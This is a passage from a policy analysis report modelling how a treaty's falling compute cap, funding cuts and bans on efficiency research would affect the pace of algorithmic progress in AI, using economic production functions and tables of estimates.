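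Calero discusses two ways to avoid slow decisions by a central body. The government could forecast progress and schedule restrictions that apply unless officials override them, or it could build circuit-breakers that automatically tighten the rules when some measure crosses a threshold. Under a circuit-breaker, a lab far below the threshold would keep all of its efficiency gain, but a lab about to cross it could lose more than the gain was worth. That lab would have a strong incentive to stop just short of the threshold or hide the result.

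A compromise would be a published schedule, corrected every few years based on the whole industry's progress. Firms would keep most of their gains between corrections, and regulators could fix a bad forecast before it did too much damage. This would probably work better than yearly adjustments for a government that mainly wanted predictable limits. A government that wanted to slow efficiency research would have to accept the measurement problems of following the leader, or ban the research directly.

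### Banning the research itself

The draft by Scher and colleagues would require each country to prohibit research that significantly improves the training of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduces the compute it requires. An international body would decide which projects to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Countries would also have to prevent anyone from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing the prohibited work, so a lab's investors would face legal risk too.

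The draft would also make a discovery hard to use commercially. Runs large enough to need approval could use only techniques on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check the code. If a team secretly found a method that tripled efficiency, it couldn't use the method on any large monitored cluster without showing inspectors evidence of a crime. It could use the method in small runs, on hidden chips or after the agreement had ended, but few investors would fund research for those uses.

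Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects such a ban to cut total effort on frontier AI research by about 90–99%. Scher reasons that criminal penalties, which might include prison, would make people less willing to do the work, and that investors would withdraw because of the legal and financial risk. The cut estimated earlier for a halving of expected revenue was 16–50%.

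Scher calls this informal estimate speculative and sensitive to how credible the enforcement is. It is most plausible for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have known addresses, many employees who could report them, and other ways to make money. A ban would deter secret government-sponsored research much less, because the government could protect its staff from prosecution and pay them well. Scher names covert state programmes among the main threats to an agreement.

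Even a cut of this size might leave enough people to make progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. If effort fell in proportion to headcount, 50 to 500 of them would continue, and the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds, according to the draft's notes. But who remained would matter more than the percentage, and most of them would presumably come from outside that group, since inspectors would watch the best-known researchers most closely.

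The draft treaty leaves researchers other work to do, because it permits and encourages specific applications such as drug discovery and robotics. Its notes cite a 1994 programme that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year, about a quarter of what Anthropic spent on research and development in six months. That seems cheap for a treaty that depends on these people not working for someone else. Some of what they learned about efficient training on medical data could still help train general models, so officials would have to judge many borderline projects.

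Recruitment would suffer as well as retention. Students choose a field years before they start work in it, and few would prepare for one that their own government had criminalized and where they couldn't publish. Labs would have trouble making up for this with higher pay, since money offsets a less interesting job much more easily than a risk of prison.

The ban might briefly speed up research before it took effect. Inspectors would approve methods that were already known, so a lab that expected an agreement would have a reason to finish its best ideas and disclose them in time for approval. A long public negotiation would give labs more time to do this.

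Criminal penalties also deter only people. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. The threat of prison would still deter the managers who start an illegal project, but a few willing people could do work that used to take a large team. Governments could monitor AI systems more intensively than human researchers, with fewer legal and ethical objections, but only on chips they had already found.

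## How much progress the remaining money would buy

How fast a government has to lower the cap depends on how fast algorithms improve, so the changes in spending estimated above have to be converted into changes in progress. Losing half its research staff doesn't necessarily halve a lab's progress, and a lab that keeps its whole budget may still slow down if new gains get harder to find. Economists make this conversion with a production function, an equation that relates research inputs to the rate of discovery.

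### The research production function

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, adapt a standard equation from the economics of growth to AI. In the version that includes researchers as well as compute, it is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − b) × (E^(1 − c) × L^c)^m

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, E is experiment compute and L is research labour. The other letters are constants:

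- c is the weight of labour relative to compute, between 0 and 1.
- m is the return to total effort. If m is 1, doubling both inputs doubles the rate of discovery. If m is lower, it less than doubles, because teams that work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- b measures how much harder new gains become as efficiency rises. If b is 0, the same effort yields the same percentage gain every year.

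Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, or the pace of research:

pace ∝ E^(m(1 − c)) × L^(mc) / A^b

If headcount falls by half, the pace of progress immediately falls to 0.5^(mc) of what it was, which is 71% if the exponent is 0.5 and 90% if it is 0.15.

An exponent of 0.5 is probably too high for labour. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab minimises its costs, each input's weight equals its share of research spending. Staff and other non-computing costs made up at most 40% of Anthropic's research spending in the first half of 2026, so c should be no more than about 0.4, and mc is lower still if m is below 1. The exponent of 0.15 matches AI forecasters' guess that a hundred times as many coders would only double research output. Coders are easier to add than people with good ideas, so 0.15 may be too low for a lab that loses its best researchers.

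Experiment compute seems to matter more. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models a pause agreed between two rival countries, assumes an exponent of 0.5, so four times the compute doubles the pace of progress. Forecasters using interviews and surveys of AI researchers estimated that ten times the compute would raise research output about 2.5 times, an exponent of 0.4. With these exponents, a lab left with a fifth of its experiment compute would keep 45% to 53% of its pace. A cap on single runs wouldn't cause such a loss by itself, but a cap on all research compute could.

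### Why a single cut fades and slower growth lasts

The pace doesn't stay where a cut leaves it. Its growth rate is

m × (growth rate of inputs) − b × pace

When inputs grow steadily, the pace rises or falls until these two terms are equal, then stays at (m/b) × (growth rate of inputs). This long-run pace doesn't depend on the level of the inputs, so a lab that loses half its people and chips will eventually improve its algorithms at the old rate, provided that its inputs then grow as fast as before.

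Cunningham and colleagues put m/b at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs had both been growing roughly threefold a year. If m and b are each 1, A drops out of the right-hand side of the equation, and efficiency rises each year by an amount proportional to the inputs. If inputs keep tripling and efficiency starts at 1, it rises by 2 in the first year, 6 in the second and 18 in the third. Halving the inputs halves each of these increases.

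| Years after the cap begins | Efficiency if nothing changes | If inputs halve once, then grow threefold a year as before | If inputs stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 27 | 14 | 4.3 |
| Gain during the third year | 3× | 2.8× | 1.3× |

The lab that halves its inputs slows down at once. But because it has used up fewer of the easier ideas, its growing inputs produce new gains more readily, and by the third year it is improving almost as fast as before. It ends up permanently about seven and a half months behind, which is how long inputs that triple every year take to double. In general, a single cut delays efficiency gains by roughly the time the inputs need to grow back to their old level.

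The lab whose inputs stop growing hardly slows at first, because it still has all of its people and chips. Its pace of progress falls to about half after one year and a quarter after three years, and it keeps falling.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the pace settles with a half-life of some months while inputs grow this quickly. The half-life is about eight months if m is 1 and about fourteen if m is 0.55, the sum of the lower exponents above.

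A fall in a firm's value on the day governments announce a treaty would cut research funding once, as would a round of layoffs. If revenue grows more slowly for as long as the treaty lasts, research inputs will also grow more slowly, which would permanently slow efficiency progress. Redirecting more of the budget to efficiency research can raise its funding only once, because its share can't keep growing. If that share rises from 20% to 60%, the lab gains the equivalent of one year of threefold growth in its efficiency research funding. If it rises to 100%, the lab gains about a year and a half of such growth.

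### Whether money can replace compute

The production function above has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between compute and labour, which means a lab can replace compute with labour fairly easily. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They collected estimates of staff, pay, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If labs responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two must be good substitutes.

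When Whitfill and Wu simply counted compute, their estimate of σ was 2.58, meaning that if researchers' pay doubled relative to the price of compute, a lab would use about six times as much compute per researcher. But a researcher working on a huge model may need huge experiments, so they also tried counting the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest model. Such experiments had become more expensive, even relative to pay, because the largest models had grown so much. With this measure, the estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments work only in fixed proportions.

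The two results conflict, and the data aren't good enough to show which is right. Nobody outside the labs knew how much compute went to research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute at every firm in every year. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024 cited earlier puts experiments at nine times final training runs, though the two figures may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't distort the results, but a change in the ratio over time would. When they calculated compute prices another way, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 means the inputs are complements rather than substitutes. They advise caution about all their results.

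A cap on single runs would change what the second version implies. Suppose a lab planned a final run of 10^27 FLOP and had nine times as much compute for experiments, enough for nine at full size. If a treaty limits runs to 10^24 FLOP and the lab keeps the same chips for experiments, it can run 9,000 at full size. The lab would then be short of people to design and interpret them. If σ is near zero, losing half of those people would cut progress by about half. If σ is 2.58, the lab could use the spare chips to make up for some of the missing staff.

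Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute is a weaker bottleneck than economists' estimates from other industries suggest. (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.) His question was how much faster research could go if a lab had unlimited AI researchers but no more chips. Estimates from other industries imply a ceiling of 2 to 100 times the present speed. A σ of about 0.7, which economists have measured in American manufacturing, gives a ceiling of about 6. Davidson thought anything below 10 implausible, for several reasons:

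- Better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips.
- Firms find new ways of working when one input becomes abundant, so estimates over long periods show easier substitution.
- The economic estimates cover more workers, but not smarter or faster ones.
- Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade, so the number of experiments near full size has fallen, and algorithms have kept improving.

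His own range for σ was about 0.83 to 1, and he stressed that he could change his mind.

The dispute matters much less for a cut in staff than for a huge increase. The table applies each value of σ to a lab with constant compute, equal weights on the two inputs, and m = 1.

| σ | Pace after losing half of the staff | Pace after losing 90% | Highest possible pace with unlimited staff |
|---|---|---|---|
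| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, simple count) | 73% | 46% | No limit |
| 1 (the production function above) | 71% | 32% | No limit |
| 0.83 (low end of Davidson's range) | 70% | 28% | 32× |
| 0.71 (close to manufacturing) | 69% | 24% | 6× |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 50% | 10% | 1× |

Halving the staff slows progress to about 70% of its previous pace for any value of σ, unless inputs must be used in fixed proportions. The estimates differ more when 90% of the staff leave, which is the smallest loss Scher expects from a ban on the research itself.

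### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Some forecasts leave out labour. For their main results, Whitfill and colleagues set c to 0, so that only experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, partly because this is plausible and partly because it simplifies the mathematics. Under this assumption, halving the growth rate of compute halves the rate of algorithmic progress. They applied the model to OpenAI's projections, in which spending on compute slows toward 2030, and forecast that AI systems able to do tasks that take a person a month, with a 50% success rate, would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

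In that model, money for salaries buys no progress, so a cap could affect efficiency research only through the money for chips. However, the paper's appendix on labour reaches the same result if labour and compute slow together, which would be likely if both depend on the same revenue.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes experiment compute, coding labour and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In one run, using one author's settings, an automated coder (AI that could replace a lab's whole coding staff) arrives in 2030. If both training compute and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039, which lengthens the wait from that point from about three years to twelve.

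Only part of that delay comes from slower research. In the rough arithmetic behind the run, algorithmic progress averages about half its normal pace. The rest of the delay comes from training runs that no longer grow. The delay also depends heavily on when compute growth stops. If it stops at the start of 2029 instead, the wait from then on increases only from about 1.2 to 2.2 years, because the lab has already bought most of the chips it needs. The 2030 baseline is out of date. In an early 2026 update, AI Futures Project reported that the same author's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

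The run is a poor model of a cap on single training runs, because labs could keep buying chips for experiments under such a cap. In Gan's model of a pause, installed compute continues to double every six months, so research capacity doubles every year even though no lab uses it to advance. A treaty that caps runs but not chips would leave a similar stock of compute available for efficiency research.

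The AI Futures model also assumes that the kind of research stays the same. One acknowledged limitation is that a lab with a great deal of labour could turn to projects that need fewer experiments. A capped lab would have a similar reason to change projects. Researchers could have made about half of the 36 innovations catalogued in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* even under very strict compute limits, so there is probably plenty of such work to do.

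### When the researchers are AI systems

Labs now use AI systems for some of their research labour, which they buy as inference. A lab can add or remove AI researchers in a day, and it doesn't need to persuade them to stay. Lower pay can absorb part of a cut to the budget for human researchers, but a lab that spends 30% less on inference gets 30% less of it unless chip rents fall.

How much research this inference buys depends on the tasks that AI can't yet do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, treats research output as a combination of code and everything else:

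research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β)

where β is the share of researchers' time that goes to coding. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that the lines of code merged per engineer at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If coding took 40% of researchers' time and the extra code was as useful as the old code, research output would have risen 8^0.4, or 2.3 times. The second assumption is generous, since AI systems may write longer code for the same job.

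*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how this could change as AI improves. In the model, better technology lets each unit of compute run more AI researchers and shrinks the set of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of people for the human-only tasks holds back the rest of the work. On this view, a capped lab should keep paying the few people whose work AI can't do and let the number of coders fall. It would then lose less progress than the drop in headcount suggests. However, the model leaves out experiment compute, so it can't show whether experiments would become the bottleneck instead.

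Cunningham and colleagues compared human and AI spending on a small efficiency problem, speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Each 1% gain in speed cost about $2,500 in human labour. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their returns soon diminished, and they made almost no further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. If that is typical, a lab could cut much of its spending on agents and lose little progress, but it couldn't replace its human researchers by spending more on agents. The agents' results came from a single run, and better models would presumably get further.

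AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were more optimistic about abundant AI labour. They guessed that it might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, partly because AI systems could design better experiments, run them at smaller scales and stop failing ones early. They also expected the time experiments take to remain a limit, and stressed how uncertain they were.

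Automation makes a cap on all research compute more severe, because AI researchers and experiments use the same chips. Suppose the exponent on experiment compute is 0.5 and the exponent on the number of AI researchers is 0.25, since many copies of one system duplicate each other's work. A fivefold cut in research compute then leaves research at 30% of its previous pace, compared with 45% if the researchers are human. Under a cap on single training runs, sharing chips helps the lab, because it can use the chips freed from a cancelled run for either AI researchers or experiments.

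Research on inference could offset some of this loss. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to treat inference efficiency as a separate stock of knowledge. If a lab doubles that efficiency, it can run twice as many AI researchers for the same money, who can then work on training efficiency. A lab whose budget halved would need one such doubling to run as many AI researchers as before.

If AI systems became good enough at research, progress would accelerate even without growing inputs. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen once each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, which is probably an overestimate, and even that figure comes to only 9% a point over the 16 points gained since early 2025. The gain per point seems to be rising,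 though, and above the 15% threshold a smaller budget would delay efficiency gains without preventing them from accelerating.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a lab spends a share s of its research budget on efficiency, and a cap reduces the budget to a fraction f of its old size. To keep the same spending on efficiency, the lab must raise the share to s/f. The share can't pass 100%, so if f is below s, even spending the whole remaining budget on efficiency would fall short of the old amount.

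Suppose a lab spends $4 billion of a $10 billion research budget on efficiency, so s is 40%. If its budget falls to $7 billion (f = 70%), it can maintain that spending by raising the share to 57%, but the whole $3 billion cut would have to come from other projects. If the budget falls to $3 billion (f = 30%), efficiency spending would fall by at least 25%, even if the lab cancelled everything else.

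A real lab would reach its limit sooner, because it has to keep some people working on safety, products and the reliability of models already on sale. If the share can't go above 80%, the same lab can make up for a falling budget only until the budget reaches $5 billion.

No lab publishes s, and its value depends heavily on what counts as efficiency research. If the term covers only cheaper pre-training, s might be 20%, and redirection could in principle offset any of the budget cuts estimated earlier (16% to 50%). If it also covers post-training and better data, as many recent estimates of efficiency growth do, s might be 70%. A lab whose budget fell by 29%, the middle estimate, would then have to stop almost all other research to keep efficiency funding at its current level. Redirection can therefore produce a large increase only if s is fairly small.

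The rule gives the most progress that redirecting the money could achieve. Whether a firm would redirect that much depends on how much of each efficiency gain it keeps, which may be little under a cap that falls as efficiency rises.

### From research to the cap

The cap has to shrink by the same factor as efficiency grows, so the yearly cut is 1 − 1/g, where g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. If efficiency triples, the cut is 67%. If research then slows to a fraction p of its former pace, the yearly factor falls from 3 to 3^p. Losing half of the researchers would leave 71% to 90% of the pace, so efficiency would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7 a year and the necessary cut would be 54% to 63%.

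The earlier estimates imply that headcount would fall by less than half, though, by 6% to 37% if expected revenue halves. Even a 37% fall would leave the necessary cut at 58% to 64%.

These figures describe the pace just after the staff leave. The pace recovers if staff and compute then resume threefold growth. With equal weights on the two inputs and m and b at 1, the cap would need to fall by 59% over the first year, 64% over the second and 66% over the third. The falling cap described earlier would ordinarily take 4.2 years to go from 10^24 FLOP to the unmonitored level of 10^22. Losing half the staff would delay that by less than four months, or by 21 months if the pace never recovered.

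The next table combines the funding and redirection effects, using the budget cuts and changes in share from the earlier sections. It assumes that staff and compute change in proportion to spending on efficiency, and again sets m and b to 1.

| What happens to research | Inputs just after the cap begins | Cut needed in year 1 | Cut needed in year 3 | Years until the cap reaches 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
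| No change | 100% | 67% | 67% | 4.2 |
| Budget falls 29%, share rises by 28% | 91% | 64% | 66% | 4.3 |
| Budget falls 50%, share rises by 10% | 55% | 52% | 65% | 4.7 |
| Budget falls 29%, share triples | 212% | 81% | 68% | 3.5 |
| Inputs grow 1.7× a year instead of 3× | 100% | 59% | 47% | 7.1 |
| Budgets stop growing, chips get 1.3× cheaper a year | 100% | 54% | 31% | 17 |

The second row uses the middle estimate of the budget cut and the response that Popp's energy elasticity implies for a doubling of prices. The funding effect is slightly larger, but it gives a treaty only about one more month. Lower pay would offset some of the loss and make the difference even smaller. In the third and fourth rows, which are near the extremes of the earlier estimates, the date shifts by about half a year in one direction and eight months in the other.

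A lasting change in growth matters far more. The fifth row shows the earlier case in which better models account for half of the growth in AI revenue. If research budgets follow revenue, their growth halves too (on a logarithmic scale), and the falling cap lasts almost three years longer. If a lab also tripled the share going to efficiency, it would stay ahead of its old path for two years and then fall behind it.

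The last row gives compute a weight of 0.6 and staff 0.4, as in Anthropic's accounts, and assumes that cheaper chips are the only source of growth. It shows how much depends on growing budgets, but it is not a forecast, because labs would also get more from AI researchers each year. A frozen budget could easily buy more than 17% more research a year. The fifth row is also too favourable to the treaty, because efficiency gains would keep revenue growing somewhat faster.

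Changing m makes little difference to the last column. If m and b are both 0.55, the third row becomes 4.7 years and the fourth 3.6. The first-year cuts move closer to 67%, but the slower recovery offsets this.

The table also assumes that efficiency would triple each year without a cap. This is much less certain than the other inputs, since the earlier estimates range from 3 to 60 times. The rate could also be lower under a cap, because algorithms seem to improve more slowly for small runs. Cunningham and colleagues report that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found pre-training gains of about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier.

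| Yearly gain in efficiency without a funding effect | Yearly cut needed | Cut needed just after headcount halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 33% | 25–31% |
| 3× | 67% | 54–63% |
| 10× | 90% | 80–87% |
| 60× | 98% | 94–98% |

Moving down one row changes the necessary cut in the cap more than halving the staff does, except at the bottom, where the cap has to fall almost to nothing every year either way. In the earlier example, where the schedule assumed efficiency would triple but it grew tenfold, the largest legal run had 3.3 times the intended effective compute after one year. If the government is right about the tripling but overlooks a severe funding effect, as in the third row of the previous table, the largest legal run will have about 70% of the intended effective compute.
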